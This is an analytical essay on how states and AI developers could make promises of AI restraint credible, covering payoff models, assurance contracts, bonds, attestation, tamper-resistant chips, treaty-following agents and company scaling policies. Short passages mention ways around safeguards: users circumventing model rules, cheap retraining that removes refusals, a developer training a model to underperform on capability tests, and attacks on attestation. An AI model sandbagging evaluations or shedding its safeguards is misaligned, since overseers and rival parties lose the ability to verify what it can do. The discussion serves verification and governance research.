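In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make a negative assurance about AI believable. Other states may fear that AI able to outperform people at most mental work would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to get its way on everything, and they might start a war to prevent this. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but think the fear alone could be dangerous. In the nuclear bargain the weaker state gives up a weapon, whereas here the stronger state keeps building AI and promises not to threaten its rivals' survival, hoping that they will not attack first.

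In the model, one state will gain an advantage over its rival and may be restrained or aggressive. The rival does not know which, and must decide beforehand whether to start a preventive war. Suppose the aggressive state would gain 10 by using its advantage, and each side would lose 4 in a preventive war. The table shows what the aggressive state would get if it had given a signal of restraint that carried a loss of 12.

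| Kind of cost | If it uses the advantage | If it refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost**, paid now | −2 | −12 |
| **Instalment cost**, paid later whatever it does | −2 | −12 |
| **Tied hands**, a penalty for breaking the promise | −2 | 0 |
| **Reducible cost**, paid now and returned if it refrains | −2 | 0 |

Sunk and instalment costs do not restrain the aggressive state, because it bears them either way and is still better off using its advantage. They do not reveal its intentions either. To stop an aggressive state from imitating a restrained one, a sunk cost would have to exceed 14, which is the gain of 10 plus the 4 from avoiding war. A restrained state would accept a cost of at most 4 to avoid the war. The state with bad intentions has more to gain from being believed, whereas in the earlier guarantor example, the guarantor that cared more about the agreement had more to gain.

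Tied hands and reducible costs can work only if a government would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain by using the advantage. Patell and Guest call the difficulty of finding a large enough loss the power shift problem. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states may no longer be able to do so. A restrained government may also become aggressive, or be followed by an aggressive one, before the advantage arrives, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem.

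American promises that leave a rival uncertain may still prevent a war, even if they would fail against a rival convinced of the worst. Suppose the rival would lose 4 units from a preventive war and 20 from being dominated. War is then worthwhile only if it thinks domination is more than 20 percent likely. If it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get one, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then abuse that advantage, the overall chance of domination is 24 percent, so the rival attacks. If American promises lower the last figure to 60 percent, the overall chance falls to 18 percent and the rival does not attack.

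### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest propose combining several measures, none of which would probably be enough alone. Regular diplomacy could give rivals some evidence about American intentions and help them notice a change, although insincere assurances are easy to give. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. But training does not always make systems follow these specifications, and users often find ways around the rules.

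The government could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, log any removal of an AI system's safeguards, and give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes. But new rules for secret weapons might alert rivals that such weapons were coming and speed up the race.

Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but wording like that of a 2014 bill might not cover an automated attack. The bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An automated attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president notify only a few congressional leaders in advance or delay notice.

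More speculative measures would put something valuable at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids a problem with money deposited with a third party, which a state could wait to get back before attacking. But the chips might be worth little compared with domination, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

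The United States could also build weapons with sensors and a lock that let them work only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to believe that nobody could fool the sensors or remove the lock, and that the United States had few other weapons. A lock that stops a weapon from working inside a rival's territory could be simpler, because it only has to establish where the weapon is.

Finally, an automatic system could disable American data centres or weapons after a first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No member could veto the penalty, whereas a veto could block the help promised at Budapest. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China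 rejected this as invalid, so even an automatic penalty depended on other countries to enforce it. A system that disabled weapons directly would not need their cooperation, but a false alarm could leave the United States defenceless.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Officials could count Ukraine's warheads as they left, but to trust an American promise about AI, a rival would have to know that the systems it can inspect are safe and that there are no others. Ruling out others could require searching the country for hidden data centres, which might expose secrets that the United States wants to keep. Even a sound inspection could soon be out of date, because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

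A state can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but many of the abilities that make AI useful for medicine or engineering also make it useful for designing weapons. A ban on AI weapons would not be enough if a permitted system could invent a weapon that worked without AI, or help build a more dangerous successor. Patell and Guest warn that blocking all such uses could prevent much valuable research.

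Private companies build most of these AI systems, but rivals may still treat them as instruments of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American power. A government promise that didn't cover the companies would do little to reassure such rivals.

A promise about AI might be easier to keep in one respect, because it might not have to last as long. Ukraine needed protection for as long as Russia was stronger, which had no foreseeable end. A rival that expects to catch up in AI within a few years needs the United States to hold back only until then.

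## Contracts, collateral and hardware in place of a trusted guarantor

Every guarantee described so far depends on someone choosing to keep a promise after a violation. Rivals can rely less on that choice by making their promises conditional on each other's, or by handing over something valuable that they will lose if they cheat. They may also be able to build machines that will not carry out actions that violate the agreement.

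### Promises that bind only if others are bound

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if a stated condition holds. The condition is often that others make and keep the same promise. An assurance contract is a simple example, because nobody who signs has to do anything until enough others have signed. France lacked this protection in 1919, when it gave up its demand for the Rhine in return for promised treaties that never took effect.

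*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a dike against flooding. If the others build it, a resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. If they don't, he gets −100 by helping and 0 by staying at home. He therefore stays at home whatever he expects the others to do. If the mayor announces that work will begin only when enough people have volunteered, no volunteer wastes his effort, but each would still rather leave the work to others. If work will begin only when everyone has volunteered, a resident who holds out prevents the dike from being built and gets 0, while volunteering gets him 900 if everyone else volunteers too.

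Even then the town may not build the dike. A resident who expects a neighbour to refuse has no reason to sign, and his refusal gives the neighbour a reason not to sign either. Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, is to pay the people who signed if too few others did.

Kling's *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods* quotes Tabarrok's example of a public good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. Suppose an organiser asks each of them for $80, needs all ten to agree, and promises $5 to everyone who agreed if the plan fails. A person who agrees gains $20 if the other nine also agree and $5 if anyone else refuses. Refusing gains nothing in either case, so all ten agree and the organiser pays no bonuses. If the organiser has misjudged them and some refuse, it owes at most nine bonuses, or $45.

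An organiser who doesn't know how much people value the good can easily misjudge them. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The organiser of a large group then earns most by requiring about half of them to sign, and the contract succeeds only half the time. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts can rarely raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who all value the good above some minimum. However, Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports that Cason and Zubrickas found in laboratory experiments that these contracts increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok, who has since worked with them, writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work.

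A bonus could also get rivals to sign a pause. Suppose the pause starts only if both A and B sign, and a foundation pays 0.1 to a party that signs alone. With the earlier payoffs, signing gives A 3 instead of 1 if B signs, and 1.1 instead of 1 if B doesn't, so both sign. But once the pause begins, each can still get 5 by cheating on the other. A crowdfunding organiser avoids this problem by collecting the money before building anything. A state cannot complete five years of restraint on the day it signs, so an assurance contract doesn't prevent it from cheating later.

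### Conditional promises in the laboratory

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, tested offers to contribute if at least a certain number of people contributed. Reischmann's working paper, *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), gives the details. In the experiment, 195 people played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a project that gave every group member 6 points. Contributing therefore left a player 4 points worse off, but if everyone contributed, each got 30 points, compared with 10 if no one did.

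In some groups, players could only contribute or refuse. In the others, they stated how many other people had to contribute before they would, and a computer picked the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions. Over the last ten rounds, the contribution rate was 93 percent with conditional offers and 60 percent without them. In a harder version, each player had a one in five chance of gaining nothing from the project, and players did not know who these people were. Among those who gained from it, the rate was 81 percent with conditional offers and 53 percent without them. A follow-up experiment in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* let players choose how much to offer. When they had complete information, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no player could have done better without another doing worse.

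Contribution rates in the early rounds were similar with and without conditions, and the advantage appeared only later. In the harder version, cooperation broke down in some groups near the end, because one player's withdrawal could release others from their promises. Looser conditions are less fragile but let someone free-ride. If four players each require three other contributors, the fifth can refuse to contribute and get 34 points while the others get 24.

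The computer carried out every offer, so nobody in the experiment could break a promise. The results show that people will make conditional promises when they can rely on enforcement, but they don't show how to enforce a promise between states.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players let computer programs decide for them, and the programs can read each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If A and B both submit this program, both cooperate and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, even though they play only once and have no guarantor.

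Tennenholtz proved a more general result, known as a folk theorem. Programs can sustain any result that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. But comparing texts is a crude test, since one extra space would make two cooperative programs race against each other. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the other program to see what it does.

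Two such programs could simulate each other forever. To avoid this, each can occasionally comply without running a simulation, and the rest of the time simulate the other and copy what it does. If a program complies without simulating one time in ten, a rival that always races gets 1.4 on average, still less than the 3 it would get by complying.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea beyond computer programs. In one of its examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, so both spouses do well to hire one. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price makes a similar commitment.

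Some conditional promises contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment instead of the resulting action. For example, a newspaper could accept only shop advertisements that produce a definite price when paired with any other advertisement it accepts. With suitable commitments of this kind, two players can reach any result that gives each at least the payoff the other could hold it down to, including results that require them to draw lots.

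Two parties can draw lots without a trusted person to toss a coin. Each secretly writes down 1 or 2. One wins if the numbers match, and the other wins if they differ. A party that chooses at random makes the odds even, whatever the other writes. Two rival states could use the same method to choose which data centre to inspect, so that neither could steer the inspectors away from a site where it was breaking the rules.

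These theorems assume that each side can read the other's commitment and that neither can revoke it afterwards. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether the players or an outsider would create them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players who reveal private information only under agreed conditions, but its devices are abstract too. In Tennenholtz's setting, the computer runs the programs but need not have the authority to carry out their decisions, so even a program's right choice may not take effect.

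Suppose B shows A a cooperative program but secretly runs one that races. B gains from the switch unless A's program is at least 50 percent likely to discover it, which is the earlier deterrence threshold when the response is certain. A conditional program removes doubt about whether a guarantor will act, but someone still has to find out which program B is running.

### Bonds, hostages and escrow

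A party that promises future restraint can give collateral now. In 1983 the economist Oliver Williamson compared some business arrangements to the hostages that rulers once exchanged. If a buyer wants a supplier to build a factory that is useful only for its orders, the buyer can invest some of its own money in the project, so that it also loses if it cancels. Williamson noted that the holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it, so the best collateral is worth a lot to the party that gives it but little to the party that holds it. For example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the one his rival would be less likely to want to keep.

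In escrow, an outsider holds an asset and releases it once the parties have met agreed conditions. With a surety bond, a company (the surety) promises to pay if its client breaks an obligation, and then tries to recover the money from the client. Builders commonly provide such bonds to the people who hire them. The surety has reason to check a client before signing, but also to dispute any claim afterwards. It might never recover its money from a government that broke an arms agreement, so a government would probably have to place its own assets in escrow.

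The bond must be large enough that the risk of losing it outweighs the gain from cheating. As before, q is the chance of timely detection, while p is now the chance that the holder then pays out the bond, H. If losing the bond is the only punishment, cheating on a compliant partner gives T − qpH and complying gives C. Complying is at least as good when

H ≥ (T − C)/(qp).

With payoffs of 5 for cheating and 3 for complying, the smallest bonds that work are as follows.

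| Chance of detection | Holder always pays out | Pays out 80% of the time | Pays out 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 3.3 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| **30%** | 6.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| **10%** | 20 | 25 | 40 |

If detection is only 10 percent likely, the bond has to be ten times the gain from cheating to deter it, even if the bond's holder is perfectly reliable. If a party expects cheating to give it a decisive lead, no bond may be large enough, because the party could then take the bond back by force.

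False alarms also limit the size of a workable bond. Suppose a cheater forfeits the bond 10 percent of the time and an honest party forfeits it 5 percent of the time. To deter cheating, the bond must then be 2/(0.10 − 0.05), or 40. An honest party expects to lose 5 percent of that, or 2, which is all it gains from pausing instead of racing (3 − 1), so it has no reason to post the bond. If false alarms were any more common, no bond could both deter cheating and be worth posting.

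The parties also have to decide who gets a forfeited bond. If the other party gets it, the money compensates the victim and honest parties lose nothing on average, but each has a reason to accuse the other falsely. If the holder gets it, the holder has a reason to find someone guilty. Destroying the bond removes both incentives but leaves the victim uncompensated.

### Who holds the bond

The holder of the collateral has a commitment problem too. If A and B each deposit 20 and the holder would lose only 10 by stealing the deposits, it would come out 30 ahead. If the parties instead divide the money equally among five holders, each would lose 10 by stealing 8, so none would gain. But the holders might collude, or one rival might put pressure on several of them.

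The United States and Iran used escrow in January 1981 to end the crisis over 52 Americans held in Tehran, because neither government wanted to go first. The United States transferred about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria confirmed that the Americans had left Iran, the Bank of England released the money, much of which went to repay Iran's bank loans. Escrow suited the situation because the exchange took only hours and Algeria could easily see whether the Americans had left.

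A longer-lasting deposit from the same agreement caused more trouble. Iran put $1 billion into an account in the Netherlands to pay American claims and agreed to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million. From late 1992 Iran let the balance stay below that level, and in 2000 the tribunal that heard the claims found that Iran had not met its obligation. A bond for a long AI pause could have the same problem if its value fell and the party that posted it refused to add more.

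A state may also fear that the holder of its collateral will seize it over an unrelated dispute. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves. Russia had not posted these reserves as collateral, but a government asked to keep collateral abroad would have reason to fear a similar freeze.

### A judge who only keeps records

A third party may not need to hold anything if it can tell others who has cheated. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled the private judges of medieval trade fairs. Merchants often dealt with strangers they might never meet again, so a victim could not punish a cheat by refusing to trade with him next time. In the model, merchants pay a judge to tell them whether a possible partner has an unpaid fine. A merchant who consulted the judge and was then cheated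 can bring a complaint. The judge can order the cheat to pay but cannot force him to. Merchants enforce the order by refusing to trade with anyone who hasn't paid.

Suppose an honest trade is worth 1 to a merchant, cheating is worth 3, and consulting the judge costs 0.1. If the merchant values each fair 90 percent as much as the one before, his future trade is worth 8.1. A fine of at least 2 cancels the gain from cheating, and he will pay any fine up to 8.1 to keep trading. But if he values each fair only 60 percent as much as the one before, his future trade is worth 1.35, so he would refuse to pay any fine large enough to deter him.

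The judge might take bribes or threaten to record false debts, but Milgrom, North and Weingast describe conditions under which the prospect of losing future fees keeps him honest. Their model may fit the history less well. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that public authorities that could enforce their rulings, including the counts of Champagne, ran the courts at the region's fairs.

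A record keeper could help an AI agreement with many members by telling chip suppliers and customers which developers had unresolved violations. It would be less useful between two great powers, since a power that shut out the other would have few other rivals to deal with instead. The merchants also knew when someone had cheated them, but the victim of a secret training run may not know about it.

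### Proving what a distant machine runs

Remote attestation proves cryptographically what software a distant machine has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and publishes the information needed to check signatures made with that key. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. A verifier then sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number stops the machine's owner from replaying an old answer.

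If the system works, the verifier knows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program. This is close to what Tennenholtz's players need, because each could check that the other was running the agreed program before complying. But the verifier does not learn whether the program is safe, and a fingerprint of the software does not identify the data fed into it. The verifier also cannot detect machines whose owner never connects them.

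The verifier also has to trust the chip's physical protection and its manufacturer, which could make a false machine look genuine. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD processors. They could also use the stolen keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server. Outsiders rarely have that in a commercial data centre, but a government that wanted to cheat in its own data centre would.

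Companies already use attestation in cloud computing. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing on AI chips, which combines attestation with encryption, did not yet support work spread across several chips. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend this protection across a rack of 72 chips. Large training runs use thousands of chips, so a verifier would still have to combine evidence from many racks.

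### Chips that enforce the rules

Petrie and colleagues go further and propose a device that would do much of a trusted third party's work. They note that the major powers would struggle to find an inspector they all trusted to enforce the rules. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

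The second processors on many chips could combine their records to prove that a model used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. This might ease the problem Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspections reassure a rival but also expose secrets. The processors could also check roughly where the chips were, or block a large training run unless several governments approved it. Blocking the run would prevent the violation, so nobody would have to decide afterwards whether to punish it.

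The device could also stop working unless its software is updated every three months. Approval to keep using the chips would then be the kind of collateral Williamson recommended, because it is valuable to the chips' owner but of little direct use to whoever controls it. But whoever controlled the updates could also use them to pressure the owner over something else.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that testing for dangerous abilities would be hard, because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Checking for this without exposing private details would be difficult. Chips outside the system are another gap. If a country owns five million AI chips and a forbidden training run needs 50,000, it could do the run with 1 percent of its chips, even if all the others were locked.

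*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres to make a hidden stockpile harder to build. National intelligence agencies would still have to look for unregistered chips.

### Who makes the lock

Rivals would also have to trust the people who design and make the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia said did not exist. An open design would let both sides look for weaknesses, though experts can miss a subtle one. *International Security Applications* suggests that each bloc could supply its own checking processor for every device, and the device would shut down if the two processors gave different answers. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, so both would want the enclosures to be hard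 to open.

The factories would need cameras, access controls and representatives of the main blocs on site. The proposal therefore still requires physical presence, but moves much of it from data centres to chip factories. This could make an agreement easier to reach, because a state might accept inspectors in a factory more readily than in a building where its military runs AI.

Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in a thousand at random and their tests always revealed tampering, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With 100 compromised devices, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, and they would have to test about 3 percent of all devices to raise it to 95 percent. A country might need many compromised chips for a secret training run, but perhaps only one to extract a powerful model from the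 protected system.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the system is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and the complexity of their rules. By late 2026 some parts existed, including attestation and tamper-resistant modules for other uses. No manufacturer is publicly known to sell AI chips with the complete system, and rival governments have not agreed on a design.

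### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A chip can enforce a limit on computing more easily than a ban on "interfering with another state's critical networks", because someone has to interpret the ban. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes leaving the interpretation to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. A treaty-following agent would normally obey the government that deployed it but refuse actions that breached a designated treaty.

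Suppose two states agree not to attack each other's power grids, and one then orders its AI agents to find and disable the other's control systems. A treaty-following agent would recognise the breach and refuse. The other state would not have to read every order given to the agents, and governments would be reluctant to share those orders. *Treaty-Following AI* also mentions agents that help states honour mutual defence commitments. A guarantor's agents could prepare sanctions or deliver supplies when the commitment was triggered, but a false alarm could trigger them too, as with any automatic response.

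The other state would still need evidence that the agents it had checked were the ones in use. Attestation could show that a machine had loaded the approved model, but not that the model would refuse every forbidden order. The deploying state might divide an attack into tasks that each looked harmless, or use human hackers or other AI systems. Patell and Guest warn that it might also cheaply retrain the model to obey forbidden orders.

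Both states would have to trust the developer that trained the agent and whoever settled disputes about what the treaty meant. If each state trained its own agents, one state's agents might refuse to carry out an attack that the other's would carry out under the same sentence of the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* considers giving treaties their own rules of interpretation and bodies to settle disputes. It concentrates on agents that states deploy rather than those that private companies use.

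The proposal depends on unfinished technical and legal work. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has marketed a military model called Defense Llama as trained on material that includes the laws of war. But a rival would need evidence that such a model would follow those laws even when its own government ordered it to break them.

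## Guarantees between AI developers

Frontier AI developers have made most of their promises of restraint in policies that each company writes, interprets and amends itself. The earliest policies consisted largely of if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment defined these as promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay work if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would not release the model until it could reliably stop users from getting that help.

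That promise depends only on what the developer's own model can do. The policies have since added conditions about what rivals do.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. The 2026 version explains that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. In terms of the payoffs used earlier, Anthropic no longer wanted to commit to accepting S, the payoff for complying while a rival races.

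The version that took effect on 8 July contains three commitments about competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

| If Anthropic has | It will |
|---|---|
| Such a model, or one coming soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
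| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their risk reduction, "as far as we can tell" |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in its notes on the April revision that it may pause whenever it sees fit, but it has not promised to pause in this case.

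Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these terms may change.

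If several developers adopted this clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Suppose A and B have safeguards of strength 10, and C releases a similar model with safeguards of strength 2. A and B could both drop to 3 and still be more protective than C. The condition about overall risk should limit how far they drop, but it does little if anyone can already get the same dangerous help from C's model.

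Google DeepMind's policy has also become more conditional. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the company said in the 2024 version that it would pause its work or add other protections if a model reached a danger threshold before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it warned that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

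People disagree about how firm the original promises were. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to them. A commenter on the post thought it would be odd if a promise to delay had carried the unstated condition "unless others are not delaying". Prussia may have been similarly surprised in 1867 when it learned how little Britain thought it had promised Luxembourg.

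### Who decides whether the condition holds

A developer may find it easier to promise restraint if the promise lapses when rivals race, because signing up is then less risky. The same condition can also give a developer that wants to race an excuse to stop complying, especially if that developer decides whether rivals are racing.

Weak monitoring can either release a developer from a promise to hold back or keep it bound, depending on the promise's terms. Suppose a developer can establish what its rivals are doing only 30 percent of the time. If it has promised to hold back once it has strong evidence that its rivals are holding back, the promise binds it at most 30 percent of the time. If it has promised to hold back unless it can confirm that a rival isn't holding back, it is released at most 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's clauses resemble the first promise and OpenAI's resembles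 the second, so weak monitoring tends to free Anthropic and bind OpenAI.

The length of the delay also depends on the vague word "significant." Suppose Anthropic is five months ahead and needs four months to make a model safe, while its nearest rival keeps working. If a lead is significant only when it exceeds three months, Anthropic can stop delaying after two months, with the work half done. If a one-month lead counts as significant, the required delay is long enough to finish the work. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even a generous reading of the clause will therefore rarely require a long delay.

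The developer also decides whether its model is dangerous enough for the clause to apply. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that one justification for the rewrite was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because this would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Some of that disincentive remains, because the two commitments that can require a delay apply only if Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable.

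This is already open to argument. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. WSOC-TV says METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but of progress in overall capabilities relative to the pace before AI contributed much to the research. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but a rival could reasonably ask why it hasn't.

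At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other developers are creating anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. These procedures may catch a careless decision, but rival developers have no say in them.

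Rivals may not even be able to tell whether a promised delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's six-week postponement, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see training begin. It does find one reason to believe that the schedule changed, which is that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provides a modest guarantee that what a listed developer tells investors is true, but it doesn't oblige the developer to keep waiting.

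Employees are another check. Anthropic must show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees, and it promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. If each of the 200 had an independent 1 percent chance of speaking out about a hidden breach, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one would do so. The real chance is probably lower, because colleagues influence one another and may own shares in the company.

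Staff can also reward restraint when they choose where to work. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says other companies then became more interested in the practice. thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safeguards, and that even Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate.

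### Calls for a common pace

By late 2026, many employees at these companies were asking for something stronger than separate company policies. Their open letter from that summer, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

The letter's signatories disagree about what should follow it, though the letter does not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter helps establish common knowledge that developers may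 need to coordinate. He wants them to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. Common knowledge would help a great deal if the developers were in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would still need someone to enforce the agreement.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democracies, and eventually making agreements with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that other CEOs replied within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

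These replies required little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would give up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. In effect, he was asking them to sink costs. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's postponement in November partly met that challenge.

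According to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman also said that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Older policies focused on the release of finished models. A hidden training run is harder for rivals to observe than a release, so the safety case is useful to them only if someone they trust can read it.

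OpenAI admitted in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. It proposed a series of capability thresholds that a developer could cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

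OpenAI wants to define the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive.

A perplexity threshold makes a better trigger than a phrase like "significant lead" because an outsider could calculate a model's perplexity, given access to the model and a text that the developer had not used in training. But developers would have to agree on the text and on how to divide it into pieces. Later training can also make a model much better at long tasks without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the threshold while its model became more dangerous. To cross the first threshold, a developer would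 have to show that it can reliably monitor its model's behaviour, and that ability is harder to express as a number. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will involve some judgment.

### Evaluators inside the company

Somebody has to make that judgment. The arrangements on offer differ in who would observe, judge, punish and pay.

| | Observes | Judges | Punishes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
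| **Embedded evaluators** | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Evaluators give opinions, the developer decides | Nobody | The developer supplies at least offices and laptops |
| **White House accord** | An internal team and an outside auditor | A committee of the developer's board | Nobody | The developer hires the auditor |
| **Federal Trade Commission** | Its own investigators | The commission, subject to the courts | The commission, through orders and later fines | Taxpayers |
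| **The law Amodei proposes** | Official or licensed testers, and embedded evaluators | A public authority | The authority, by blocking training or release | Not settled |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would have desks, access badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. They could notice a training run that the company had left out of its published reports, or a safeguard that it had described but not implemented.

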